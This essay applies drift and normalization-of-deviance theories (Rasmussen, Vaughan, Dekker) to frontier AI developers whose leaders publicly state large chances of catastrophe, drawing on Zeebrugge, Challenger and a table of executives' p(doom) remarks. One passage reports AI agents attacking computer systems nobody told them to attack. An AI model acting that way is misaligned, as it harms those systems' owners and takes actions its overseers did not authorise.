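# Openly stated risk-taking by AI company leaders and the drift explanation of safety failure

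## The migration model and the problem of openly stated risk

In safety research, a drift model explains accidents as the result of many small, mostly unnoticed changes in ordinary work that gradually move an organization toward disaster, without anyone deciding to take the risk. Researchers developed these models by studying ferries, spacecraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Some now apply them to companies that build advanced AI, but this is difficult because the heads of several of these companies say publicly that their technology may end in catastrophe.

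In March 1987 a British car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Different departments of the ferry company had each been saving a little time or money, and none believed it was gambling with passengers' lives. By contrast, in September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a conference in Washington that there was a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Anthropic continued building AI. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, but added that this did not mean halting the training of models. The ferry managers could say afterwards that they had not seen the disaster coming, but Amodei will not be able to say that if AI does go as badly as he warned.

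### How the model works

The best-known drift model comes from Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk for several decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. He began as an engineer designing safety systems for hazardous plants. As he studied accident records, his focus shifted from the machinery to the operators, then to the people who planned the operators' work, and finally to managers and legislators. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) set out what later writers call the migration model.

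Rasmussen objected to accident investigators' habit of blaming human error, which they do in 70 to 80 percent of cases. He thought the figure was unsurprising and not very useful. People at work practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can stage a strike simply by following every rule. After any accident, an investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule, and that person was usually doing what everybody did. Rasmussen wanted to know what led everybody to work that way.

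Rasmussen's answer starts from the freedom that every job leaves the worker. Instructions set the goal and some of the steps, and the worker decides the rest, such as the order of tasks, the pace, and which checks to do carefully and which at a glance. He calls the ways of doing the work that remain open the space of possibilities. It has three boundaries. Beyond one, the operation costs more than it earns, and the business fails. Beyond another, the workload is more than the staff can bear. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or the safety boundary, beyond which the work can no longer be relied on to stay safe.

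Two steady pressures act on behaviour inside this space. Rasmussen calls them gradients, meaning slopes that make one direction easier than the others. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes work away from economic failure. Staff find an effort gradient, which pushes work away from excessive workload, since most people prefer the easier of two ways to do a job. Together the gradients push work toward the safety boundary, which nobody notices until the work has crossed it, whereas people feel financial and physical strain every day.

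Local conditions change all the time, as when a colleague is ill, a delivery is late or the weather turns. People adjust in all directions, which Rasmussen compares to the "Brownian movements" of the molecules in a gas. On their own, these adjustments lead nowhere in particular, but the slope turns them into a search. Suppose a crew tries ten small variations on a procedure in a month, and five of them save a minute. The crew keeps those five and drops the slow ones, and next month's variations start from there. Nobody has to intend the cumulative result. Rasmussen calls this a systematic migration toward the boundary, and an accident may follow where crossing it is irreversible.

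In Rasmussen's diagram, safety campaigns push the other way, as a counter-gradient that keeps the perceived boundary inside the real one and so leaves a margin for error. He expected little from them in the long run, because a campaign works only while it continues and the cost pressure never stops. He also distrusted the engineer's remedy of a wider margin, because people adapt to that too, citing ships' radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and visible and to let people practise working near it.

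That preference shows what he thought the problem was. In the migration model, people approach the boundary largely because they cannot see it, though Rasmussen also asked, in passing, whether decision-makers who can see it are committed to staying back. The course text *Rasmussen and practical drift* adds that the boundary is fuzzy and can shift when the technology changes, so nobody could draw it accurately in advance. It also distinguishes drift, a by-product of people adapting to their work, from the deliberate tactic of pursuing a known goal in steps too small for opponents to notice.

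### Why layered defences hide the movement

In the most hazardous industries, a dangerous trend often produces no near misses that would reveal it. Rasmussen attributes this to their main protection, defence in depth. Designers build in several independent safeguards, so that harm follows only if all of them fail together. A breach of any one safeguard therefore has no immediate, visible effect, because the others still hold, and the person who skipped a check concludes that skipping it is harmless.

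Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has three independent safeguards and each fails on one occasion in a hundred. All three then fail together once in a million occasions. If two of them lapse to save a little money or effort, the chance of disaster on each occasion rises ten thousandfold, to one in a hundred. Yet on ninety-nine occasions out of a hundred, the staff see exactly what they saw before, so experience is a very poor way to detect this kind of change. Rasmussen notes that formal risk calculations for nuclear plants assume that somebody keeps measuring, during operation, how often each separate defence fails. Without those measurements, the calculations describe only the plant as it was designed.

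Defence in depth also makes one person's safety depend on another's conduct. A shortcut on the bridge of a ship may be dangerous only if someone on the car deck has taken one too, and neither can see the other. Rasmussen concludes that under lasting cost pressure the defences are likely to decay systematically, until even an ordinary slip can trigger an accident. If someone prevented that slip, another would probably trigger the accident later.

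### Zeebrugge

Rasmussen's worked example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left its berth on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized. The British government's page on the disaster, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the number of deaths as 193. The formal investigation had confirmed 188 when it reported in September 1987.

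Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree with two main branches. The first concerns the ship's stability. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier. The designers were responsible for the stability analysis. Truck companies routinely sent vehicles loaded beyond their declared weight, and passenger traffic managers let too many people aboard. Each of these left the ship with less reserve stability once water came in.

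The other branch leads to how the crew left the dock. Operations management had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change its docking procedure. It also wrote the standing orders and applied the time pressure. The captain planned around both, and the crew settled into habits and rules of thumb that fitted the timetable. Under one official rule, if no officer reported a problem by sailing time, the captain was to assume that the ship was ready for sea, which included assuming that the doors were shut.

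Every decision in the tree made sense to the person who made it. A scheduler who moved a ship to another route was solving a scheduling problem and had no reason to think about truck weights, the shipyard's additions or the crew's habits at sailing time. Some of the decisions were made in different firms, since the shipyard, the ports and the truck companies each had their own management. Rasmussen wrote that the decision-makers "very likely will not see the wood for the trees" beforehand, although an investigator can lay out the whole tree afterwards.

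He claimed the same pattern for the chemical disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal and for the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, citing court reports and his own earlier papers. This support is weaker than his confident wording suggests. Anyone who works backwards from an accident will find departures from procedure, and *Rasmussen and practical drift* cites two well-known safety researchers who make this point. Sidney Dekker observes that safe outcomes may have as many deviations behind them as accidents do. Erik Hollnagel holds that variation in performance is normally a drift toward success, as people learn to handle uncertainty. The *Herald* case shows convincingly that reasonable decisions can combine to cause a disaster, but a study of disasters cannot show how often similar decisions lead to no disaster.

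### AI developers and p(doom)

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are the main American ones, and China has several. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial competition among a handful of laboratories, as well as rivalry between the United States and China.

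People in and around these companies use the half-joking expression p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number is imprecise because speakers often leave out the time period, whether they are assuming that someone builds superhuman AI, and what they count as doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls the word a catch-all that covers both people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems slipping out of human control. By the same account, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had given those odds before takeoff. Amodei's 25 percent is also ambiguous. He gave it when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he told Axios he hated, and "really,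 really badly" could cover outcomes well short of extinction. The figure also measures the danger from AI as a whole, not how much of that danger Anthropic adds or removes by taking part.

Even so, a p(doom) of this size from a chief executive is hard to fit into the migration model as it stands. The estimate does not show where the safety boundary is, but by giving it, the executive concedes that the boundary exists and that the company is moving toward it. No manager in the Zeebrugge tree had made a similar concession.

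### Four explanations

There are four main possible explanations for why the companies continue. The drift explanation is that many small adaptations to cost, workload and deadlines are moving them toward danger without anyone having chosen this. The conviction explanation is that their leaders have thought the matter through, believe that continuing is right, and would change their minds if the evidence changed. The competition explanation is that a company that would prefer to slow down keeps going because it expects rivals to overtake it. The ideology explanation is that the leaders share beliefs about technology and history that make continuing seem necessary, and that contrary evidence hardly changes these beliefs.

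Barkett and colleagues argue for the drift explanation, in which every generation of AI released without catastrophe lowers the standard of proof for the next, much as each Space Shuttle flight that survived damage to its seals made the next launch easier to approve. They stress that the Shuttle engineers and managers sincerely believed the fatal launch was safe.

Some of what Amodei writes suggests conviction. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of cures and wealth or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He also says he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Someone open to evidence would behave roughly this way, although he revised his view of how fast to build AI, not whether to build it.

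A departing Anthropic researcher blamed competition in September 2026. In a broadcast carried by TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that the researcher had not singled out Anthropic, but had complained that no private company could do this work safely amid competitive forces and the race with China.

As evidence of ideology, a critic might cite Amodei (2026), who in *The Adolescence of Technology* calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If powerful AI is coming regardless, declining to build it achieves little. The phrase alone is weak evidence of ideology, since a person can also come to believe in inevitability by looking at the facts.

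The explanations imply different responses to a change in circumstances. A company that takes risks because of competition should slow down once its rivals do, and one led by conviction should slow down when the evidence worsens, even if its rivals do not. A company driven by ideology would not respond much to either change. A drifting company would need someone to show it how much risk it was taking before it slowed down.

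In practice, the drift and competition explanations may well combine. Rasmussen included competition in his model as the source of the cost pressure that starts the migration, so the two explanations differ only on whether the people involved can see where that pressure is taking them. Different explanations may also hold at different levels of one company. A chief executive can knowingly accept the overall risk while teams several levels below shorten a test or waive a review, each for a good local reason, so that the risk the company is taking is not quite the one the chief executive accepted.

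## What drift theories say about knowledge and choice

The public warnings of AI company leaders contradict the drift explanation only if drift requires people to be ignorant of the danger. A chief executive who announces a 25 percent chance of disaster is not ignorant of it. But if drift means that nobody kept track of how far each small step went, the announcement may make little difference. The researchers who developed the theory wrote passages that support both readings.

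### Drift that nobody notices

In its strict form, drift theory is about risk that nobody sees. Pruchnicki and Dekker write in *Drifting into failure* (2013) that accidents follow periods of gradually increasing but "essentially unrecognised" risk. Rasmussen made much the same point about Zeebrugge, where no decision-maker could judge the state of defences that depended on other departments. Dekker gives an example in *Why we need new accident models*, with a number for almost every step.

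In 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 airliner, crashed into the Pacific off California after a mechanism in its tail snapped. A nut moving up and down a long screw tilted the horizontal part of the tail. The thread between them carried a load of about 5,000 pounds, and without grease it wore away. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 maintenance planners replaced the limit in hours with a limit of eight months, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours.

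The airline also lengthened the interval between wear measurements, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Mechanics last measured the wear on the accident aircraft in 1997. They found it exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inch, measured again, got a better figure and released the plane. Nobody had to record such readings, so nobody could have noticed a trend in them. According to Dekker, no one broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals.

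Like Rasmussen, he blames lopsided feedback, since an airline can measure how much a longer interval saves but not how much it reduces safety. Nobody in the Alaska case accepted a higher chance of a crash, because nobody had worked out that the chance was higher.

### *Challenger* and the amoral calculator

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* makes the fullest argument that organizations can reach disaster without choosing it. Vaughan, a sociologist, disputes the idea that managers are "amoral calculators" who break a law or safety norm when the gains outweigh the likely penalty. Regulators rely on this idea when they use punishment to deter companies. Vaughan objects that researchers have seldom tested it, because they rarely get to observe managers deciding. She cites Peter Grabosky, who examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and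 found careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks in only two.

Her own case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that in the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather endangered the O-rings, rubber seals in the solid rocket boosters that the company built. The accepted explanation afterwards was an amoral-calculator story. In this account, Congress had underfunded the shuttle and NASA needed more flights to earn income from launching commercial satellites, so managers overrode the engineers and broke rules about passing safety concerns to their superiors.

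Vaughan checked this against the presidential commission's archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She found that the managers' supposed violations had conformed to NASA's rules, and concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal after repeating it without disaster.

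Part of her explanation is how the evidence reached the engineers. Most flights came back with no booster damage. When damage occurred, it looked random, and each time the team found a local cause, fixed it and calculated that the problem was within acceptable limits. That conclusion then became the standard for judging the next, slightly worse case. If the damage had appeared all at once, or on every flight, the signal might have been strong enough to make the team doubt its conclusion.

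Outside pressure sustained the belief. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising routine flights that would largely pay for themselves, so a long halt for more tests was unattractive. The engineers also had to meet standards of quantitative proof inherited from the Apollo moon programme and follow a growing number of procedures. Obeying every procedure reassured them that their answer was right. Senior reviewers could have intervened, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and most of what they knew about the boosters came from the booster team. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that information gets lost through specialization, hierarchy and distance without anybody hiding it.

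All of this recurred on the eve of the launch, when 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin. To save time they divided up the charts and sent them without checking them together, and NASA managers found errors that weakened the case for waiting. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and their administrators reversed the engineers' recommendation. People at the other sites never learned that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be called off. All but one of them left the call expecting further damage but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing, in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak.

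After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches, and the connection was clear. The team had the data to make this comparison but never did.

Vaughan gives strong evidence that managers did not break rules to keep to a schedule, but weaker evidence that nobody knowingly took a chance, since people can gamble within the rules. Engineers knew of the danger and had recommended against launching, but their worry did not count because they could not express it in the quantitative form that NASA required.

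Rejecting the amoral calculator explanation also does not rule out other kinds of calculation. Vaughan defines a calculation as amoral when self-interest, money or politics taints it so that intentional wrongdoing or harm results. An AI executive who thinks that continuing is best for humanity, even with a one-in-four chance of disaster, is also calculating, but does not fit that definition and does not much resemble the *Challenger* engineers either.

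### Room for an informed manager

Rasmussen thought that companies sometimes approach danger deliberately. He wrote that commercial success implies exploiting the benefit of "operating at the fringes of the usual, accepted practice", and that exploring those fringes in critical situations necessarily risks crossing the limits of safe practice. A company that operates there for profit has chosen to do so, even if it misjudges where the limits are. The passage is better evidence that companies approach the limits deliberately than that they cross them deliberately, since Rasmussen goes straight on to describe disasters as the result of migration.

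Rasmussen is more explicit in his list of questions to ask about anyone who controls a hazard. He first asks whether they can keep the work safe, which depends on whether they have clear objectives, accurate information about the state of the system, and the skill to act on it. He then asks whether they will keep it safe, and separates commitment from awareness. Commitment concerns priorities, such as whether management will pay to maintain the defences and whether regulators manage to influence management. Awareness concerns whether people know the safety limits and whether anything in their daily work prompts them to think about risk.

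He treats these questions separately, so a manager can pass one and fail the other. The scheduler who moved the *Herald* to Zeebrugge may have cared a great deal about safety and known nothing about overloaded trucks. Another manager may know the limits well and still spend the maintenance money elsewhere. The model allows for this second manager but does little to explain how such a person came to have those priorities, beyond the observation that markets, careers, financial forecasts and protection against major accidents run on different time horizons.

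Dekker likewise writes that insiders "often" do not see the drift, which leaves open that they sometimes do. He adds that even when they know they have loosened a limit, they may judge the potential loss to be small compared with the immediate gain. This describes an informed trade-off, but it does not easily fit AI leaders, because someone who speaks of a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" is not describing a small potential loss. Moreover, research by James March and Zur Shapira, which Vaughan cites, found that managers take fewer risks when the stakes are greater.

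Vaughan concedes the most, accepting that the social setting of a decision "can and does produce amoral calculation". She discusses executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry who fixed prices together. They told a researcher they knew this was illegal, but they did not regard it as deviant because everyone in the industry did it. Knowing the relevant facts therefore does not by itself protect people from normalization, which can change what those facts seem to require of them. Something similar could happen among AI developers if stating a high p(doom) became ordinary and no one was expected to act on it, though this is conjecture.

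### Fitting stated risk acceptance into the model

Stated risk acceptance means saying publicly that one's line of work carries a substantial chance of catastrophe while continuing to do it. There are three plausible ways to reconcile this with the drift explanation, but each faces a serious objection.

One is that leaders know a safety boundary exists but do not know where it lies. A passage by Rasmussen in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* supports this, pointing out that a calculated risk figure is a theoretical construct connecting a number to a model of the plant and to assumptions about how people will run it. The figure becomes useful for daily management when the operators treat those assumptions as conditions and keep checking that they hold. A p(doom) is a personal estimate and need not come with conditions to check. A manager cannot use it to judge whether shortening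 next week's test will bring the company closer to the boundary. Rasmussen also thought that people stay near the edge of control by sensing how the system responds to them rather than by consulting an abstract variable such as risk. A chief executive could sincerely believe the 25 percent estimate and still notice nothing alarming on an ordinary working day.

But anyone who knows there is a boundary ahead and cannot see it has a reason to slow down. The Zeebrugge managers lacked that reason because they were not thinking about a boundary at all. Uncertainty about where the boundary is explains why a company cannot safely stay close to it, but not why the company keeps going. Explaining that requires looking at the company's priorities or its rivals.

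Leaders may also choose a risk openly while the staff below them drift. *Challenger* offers a partial precedent. Vaughan traces the pressure on the engineers to political bargains that top NASA officials, Congress and the administration had made years earlier. Those leaders made routine, economical flight a priority, gave much of the work to contractors and let civilians fly to promote the agency. Under that pressure, the engineers came to accept booster damage as normal. Teams in an AI company might likewise add to a risk their chief executive had knowingly accepted.

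Drift cannot explain why the leader accepted any risk in the first place. The people who made NASA's trade-offs did not intend harm and regarded what they were doing as normal, whereas a leader who gives one-in-four odds of a bad outcome has accepted a large risk before any team cuts corners. That estimate may already include the risk from careless work, since it covers how AI as a whole will turn out.

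The model might also apply to the industry as a whole. After several tanker and ferry accidents, Rasmussen mapped the conflicts among the organizations responsible for safety at sea. The shipping market was depressed in the 1980s, and competition kept underwriters and national authorities from restraining shipowners. Owners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and neither group kept legislators properly informed. As each organization dealt with its own commercial troubles, together they lost control of the hazard. Similarly, an AI chief executive might be able to describe the industry's commercial pressures accurately but be unable to end them.

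If everybody can see where the pressure leads, however, the drift explanation becomes almost the same as the competition explanation. The comparison also understates how much AI leaders control. In Rasmussen's model, management creates the cost gradient. The heads of the few frontier AI developers set budgets and release dates that their rivals have to respond to, so each leader is partly a source of the pressure they all describe.

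The most useful of these ideas is that leaders choose the risk while their staff drift. It keeps drift's distinctive feature, small changes that nobody adds up, and places it among the staff, where a researcher could look for it. The leaders' own decision still needs another explanation.

### Visible boundaries and very rare accidents

Rasmussen wanted decision-makers at every level to be able to see the safety boundary. In *Critical Issues*, he gives an organizational reason. When a safety department separate from production succeeds, it has no visible results, so it is among the first things cut when money is short. An indicator of the remaining safety margin would give decision-makers something to weigh against the savings.

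Rasmussen expected people to use information about the safety boundary to work closer to it. He argued that operating near a known boundary may be safer than demanding a wide margin that will erode unpredictably. His theory is therefore consistent with informed people approaching the boundary. But his remedy depends on people knowing where the boundary is. It also depends on their having a chance to learn to cope there, as a driver learns to correct a skid, and nobody can practise recovering from human extinction.

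When people acknowledge a danger and approach it without meeting either condition, more information will probably not stop them. Their problem is commitment, which calls for different measures, such as money that managers cannot divert from maintaining safeguards, and regulators with enough power to change a company's priorities.

Rasmussen's classification of hazards makes the difficulty worse. He sorted them into three classes by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does. Injuries at work are frequent and small, so safety officers can count them and manage by statistics. Air crashes, train collisions and hotel fires are less common, and designers improve their defences by studying the latest one. Reactor meltdowns and runaway reactions in chemical plants are so destructive, and must be so rare, that engineers cannot wait to learn from them. They have to predict how an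 accident would unfold and calculate its probability. An AI catastrophe would clearly belong to this third class.

He observed that people in a mature society accept a type of accident less often the more damage it does. His graph of this has a slope of minus 45 degrees on logarithmic scales, so an accident ten times as bad has to be ten times as rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society tolerates an accident that kills ten people once every ten years. It would then tolerate one that kills ten thousand once in ten thousand years, and one that kills eight billion once in eight billion years. If a p(doom) of 25 percent refers to extinction within a few decades, it is far above this line. The line describes what societies seem to have accepted in the past, though, and does not prove what they ought to accept.

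For the most destructive hazards, Rasmussen also describes a procedure for accepting risk, in which a plant gets permission to run only after analysts show that the predicted risk to society is acceptable. An AI company leader who openly states and accepts a risk skips most of this procedure. The risk estimate comes from one person's judgement, and the company that creates the risk also accepts it.

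AI developers probably could not follow the full procedure even if they wanted to. The method suits well-defined hazards in tightly coupled systems, such as reactors, whose structure largely determines what can go wrong. Rasmussen considered extending it to less structured work an unsolved research problem, and in *Critical Issues* he described even identifying hazards in industrial plants as more an art than a science. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are more diffuse and harder to measure than a damaged seal. An AI catastrophe would be too large for developers to learn from afterwards, so they would need to calculate the risk in advance, but the hazard is still too poorly defined for that.

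### What would count against drift

The drift model is so flexible that it may explain any outcome. Dekker writes that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes", and that only hindsight or omniscience would let anyone link the side effects of a decision to actual risk. If so, any company that has an accident must have drifted, and a company that hasn't had one may still be drifting.

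Barkett and colleagues admit part of this problem. They write that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the disaster it predicts, and that evidence merely consistent with normalization does not prove it. They also grant that people in AI safety are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, but reply that awareness is not enough while the organizational structures stay the same. This may well be true, but a critic can fairly ask what would count against the model if ignorance of the risks supports it and awareness of them does not weaken it.

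They do propose a partial test, based on how companies revise their published safety rules. If the revisions follow new safety information, the company is probably learning, and if they follow competitive events, it is probably normalizing. The test could separate drift from learning but not from deliberate choice, because a leader who knowingly traded safety for speed would also loosen the rules when a rival moved ahead.

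Internal records would make a better test, as Vaughan's research shows. She worked from documents that NASA and its contractors had written before the accident. If these had included a memo weighing the odds of losing the shuttle against the cost of delay, it would have supported the amoral calculator explanation and counted against her conclusion. She found no evidence of that kind of calculation.

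If an AI company is drifting, its records should show a series of small changes, each with a sensible local reason, but include no document that adds them up or compares the total with the risk that the leaders accepted. Drift would not explain a release if the people with authority to stop it had a measurement showing that an important safeguard had failed, recorded that going ahead would substantially raise the chance of catastrophe, and went ahead anyway, though it might explain how the safeguard came to fail. A leader's public p(doom) is much weaker evidence than such a record, because it concerns AI in general and does not show what the leader knew when approving any particular model.

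## What AI company leaders have said about catastrophe

The leaders' public warnings are the main reason to doubt the drift explanation, so their exact wording and sincerity matter.

They came closest to a common position in May 2023, with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to CIO Dive, it had more than 300 signatories at its release, including Microsoft's technology chief but nobody from Amazon. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute lists two co-founders of xAI as signatories, but not Elon Musk, who heads the company. The statement doesn't give a probability, mention the signatories' own products, or commit them to slow down.

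Individually, the leaders have made both stronger and weaker statements. The Future of Life Institute keeps a record of these statements by company through November 2025. Fortune (2023) and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) give Amodei's early estimates, and *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) summarizes a long Bloomberg interview with him. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted Altman, and Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* quoted Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia.

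| Leader | Date and setting | Words | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023, interview | "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | Fortune |
| | By October 2023 | 10 to 25 percent that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Newcomer |
| | September 2025, Axios conference | "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Axios |
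| | June 2026, Bloomberg interview | 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational collapse (a summary, not a quotation) | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | "AI will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" | Future of Life Institute |
| | 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | Future of Life Institute |
| | 2025, blog post | Living through the arrival of superhuman AI will feel "impressive but manageable" | Future of Life Institute |
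| | September 2026, to Axios | "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2014 | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Future of Life Institute |
| | September 2023, to US senators | "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all" | Future of Life Institute |
| | 2024, summit in Saudi Arabia | 10 to 20 percent that AI "goes bad" | Future of Life Institute |
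| | July 2025, after releasing the model Grok 4 | If it turns out badly, "at least like to be alive to see it happen" | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025, interview with *Time* | "it could also be terribly destructive" | Future of Life Institute |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025, AI summit in Paris | "The biggest risk could be missing out" | Future of Life Institute |
| | 2025, podcast | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Axios |
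| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2024, podcast | Deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks" | Future of Life Institute |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026, CBS interview | "There is a 0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 | Hong |

Amodei has given nearly the same number for three years, but the outcome he applies it to has changed. Altman's tone has changed much more. In 2023 he urged the Senate to license AI developers, and in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. His company, OpenAI, continued to describe the risks in graver terms than he did. In November 2025 it wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at all kinds of thinking, as "potentially catastrophic". Altman moved back toward this position in September 2026, when he agreed with Amodei on the "need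 to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026).

Musk sounds more fatalistic. He thinks AI will probably turn out well, but said in 2025 that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it won't. Hassabis warns of the risk but doesn't give odds. Pichai, Google's CEO, thinks the underlying risk is high but is optimistic. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he reasons that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

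Other leaders reject the premise. Zuckerberg worries more about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company controlling very strong AI than about the AI itself. Huang accepts that safety is a legitimate concern but dismisses the forecasts. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that a 10 percent estimate from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He has a point, since Hinton himself calls such estimates wild guesses. But Huang's own estimate of zero is no better founded, and he applied it only to 2030.

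Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is little evidence of what he believes. Peng Zhang, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a Future of Life Institute statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

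### What the figures measure

A p(doom) depends heavily on which outcome the speaker has in mind. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, gave two estimates together. He put a 20 percent chance on most humans dying within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance on humanity irreversibly messing up its future in the same period. Both estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

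The company leaders are rarely so careful. "Go wrong" and "goes bad" are as vague as "really, really badly", and Huang's zero is the only figure in the table with a date. Amodei may therefore have been answering different questions when he said 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2025, so the two figures don't show that he grew more worried.

A single figure also doesn't show what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. The book's website objects to p(doom) for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think catastrophe is nearly impossible to prevent, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in defence of building AI. He rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how developers build AI and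 how societies govern it. If so, his 25 percent estimate is partly a forecast of how well he and his competitors will behave.

The most important ambiguity is between total risk, from AI as a whole, and marginal risk, the change that one company's participation makes to that total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk is 25 percent with a company in the field and would be 27 percent without it. Its chief executive could announce the 25 percent and consistently believe that closing the company would make the world more dangerous. If the total without the company would instead be 20 percent, the company would be adding five percentage points, but outsiders could not tell that from the same announcement.

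In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei maintained that Anthropic's actions lower the probability of collapse more than they raise it. This is very hard to check, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Several companies could believe the same about themselves, and each could be right if the others carry on. The total probability of collapse would still be 25 percent, and it might be far lower if they all stopped.

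The distinction also weakens these figures as evidence against drift. Drift inside one company would change its marginal contribution, which the leaders' numbers don't measure. If a year of shortened tests at one developer raised the total risk from 25 percent to 25.5, no chief executive would revise a round number offered as a gut feeling. A leader can therefore announce a p(doom) every year without revealing that the company is drifting.

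The leaders' estimates are not unusual among AI researchers. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended major academic AI conferences, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, assuming someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The questions differed, so the three results do not show a trend. They do show that many people with no AI company to promote give figures in Amodei's range, though these figures are also guesses.

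### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

If leaders talk about catastrophe only for effect, they should talk about it differently in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains that some of their correspondence is public because of a court case between Musk and Altman, and that OpenAI released more on its blog in 2024.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He then suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran at the time, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the people working on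 it would receive start-up-like pay.

That November he sent Musk a plan for the new organization's board. In the emails that OpenAI published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". OpenAI announced its existence the next month. Musk also expressed alarm in private, writing in a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis might create a dictatorship based on human-level AI.

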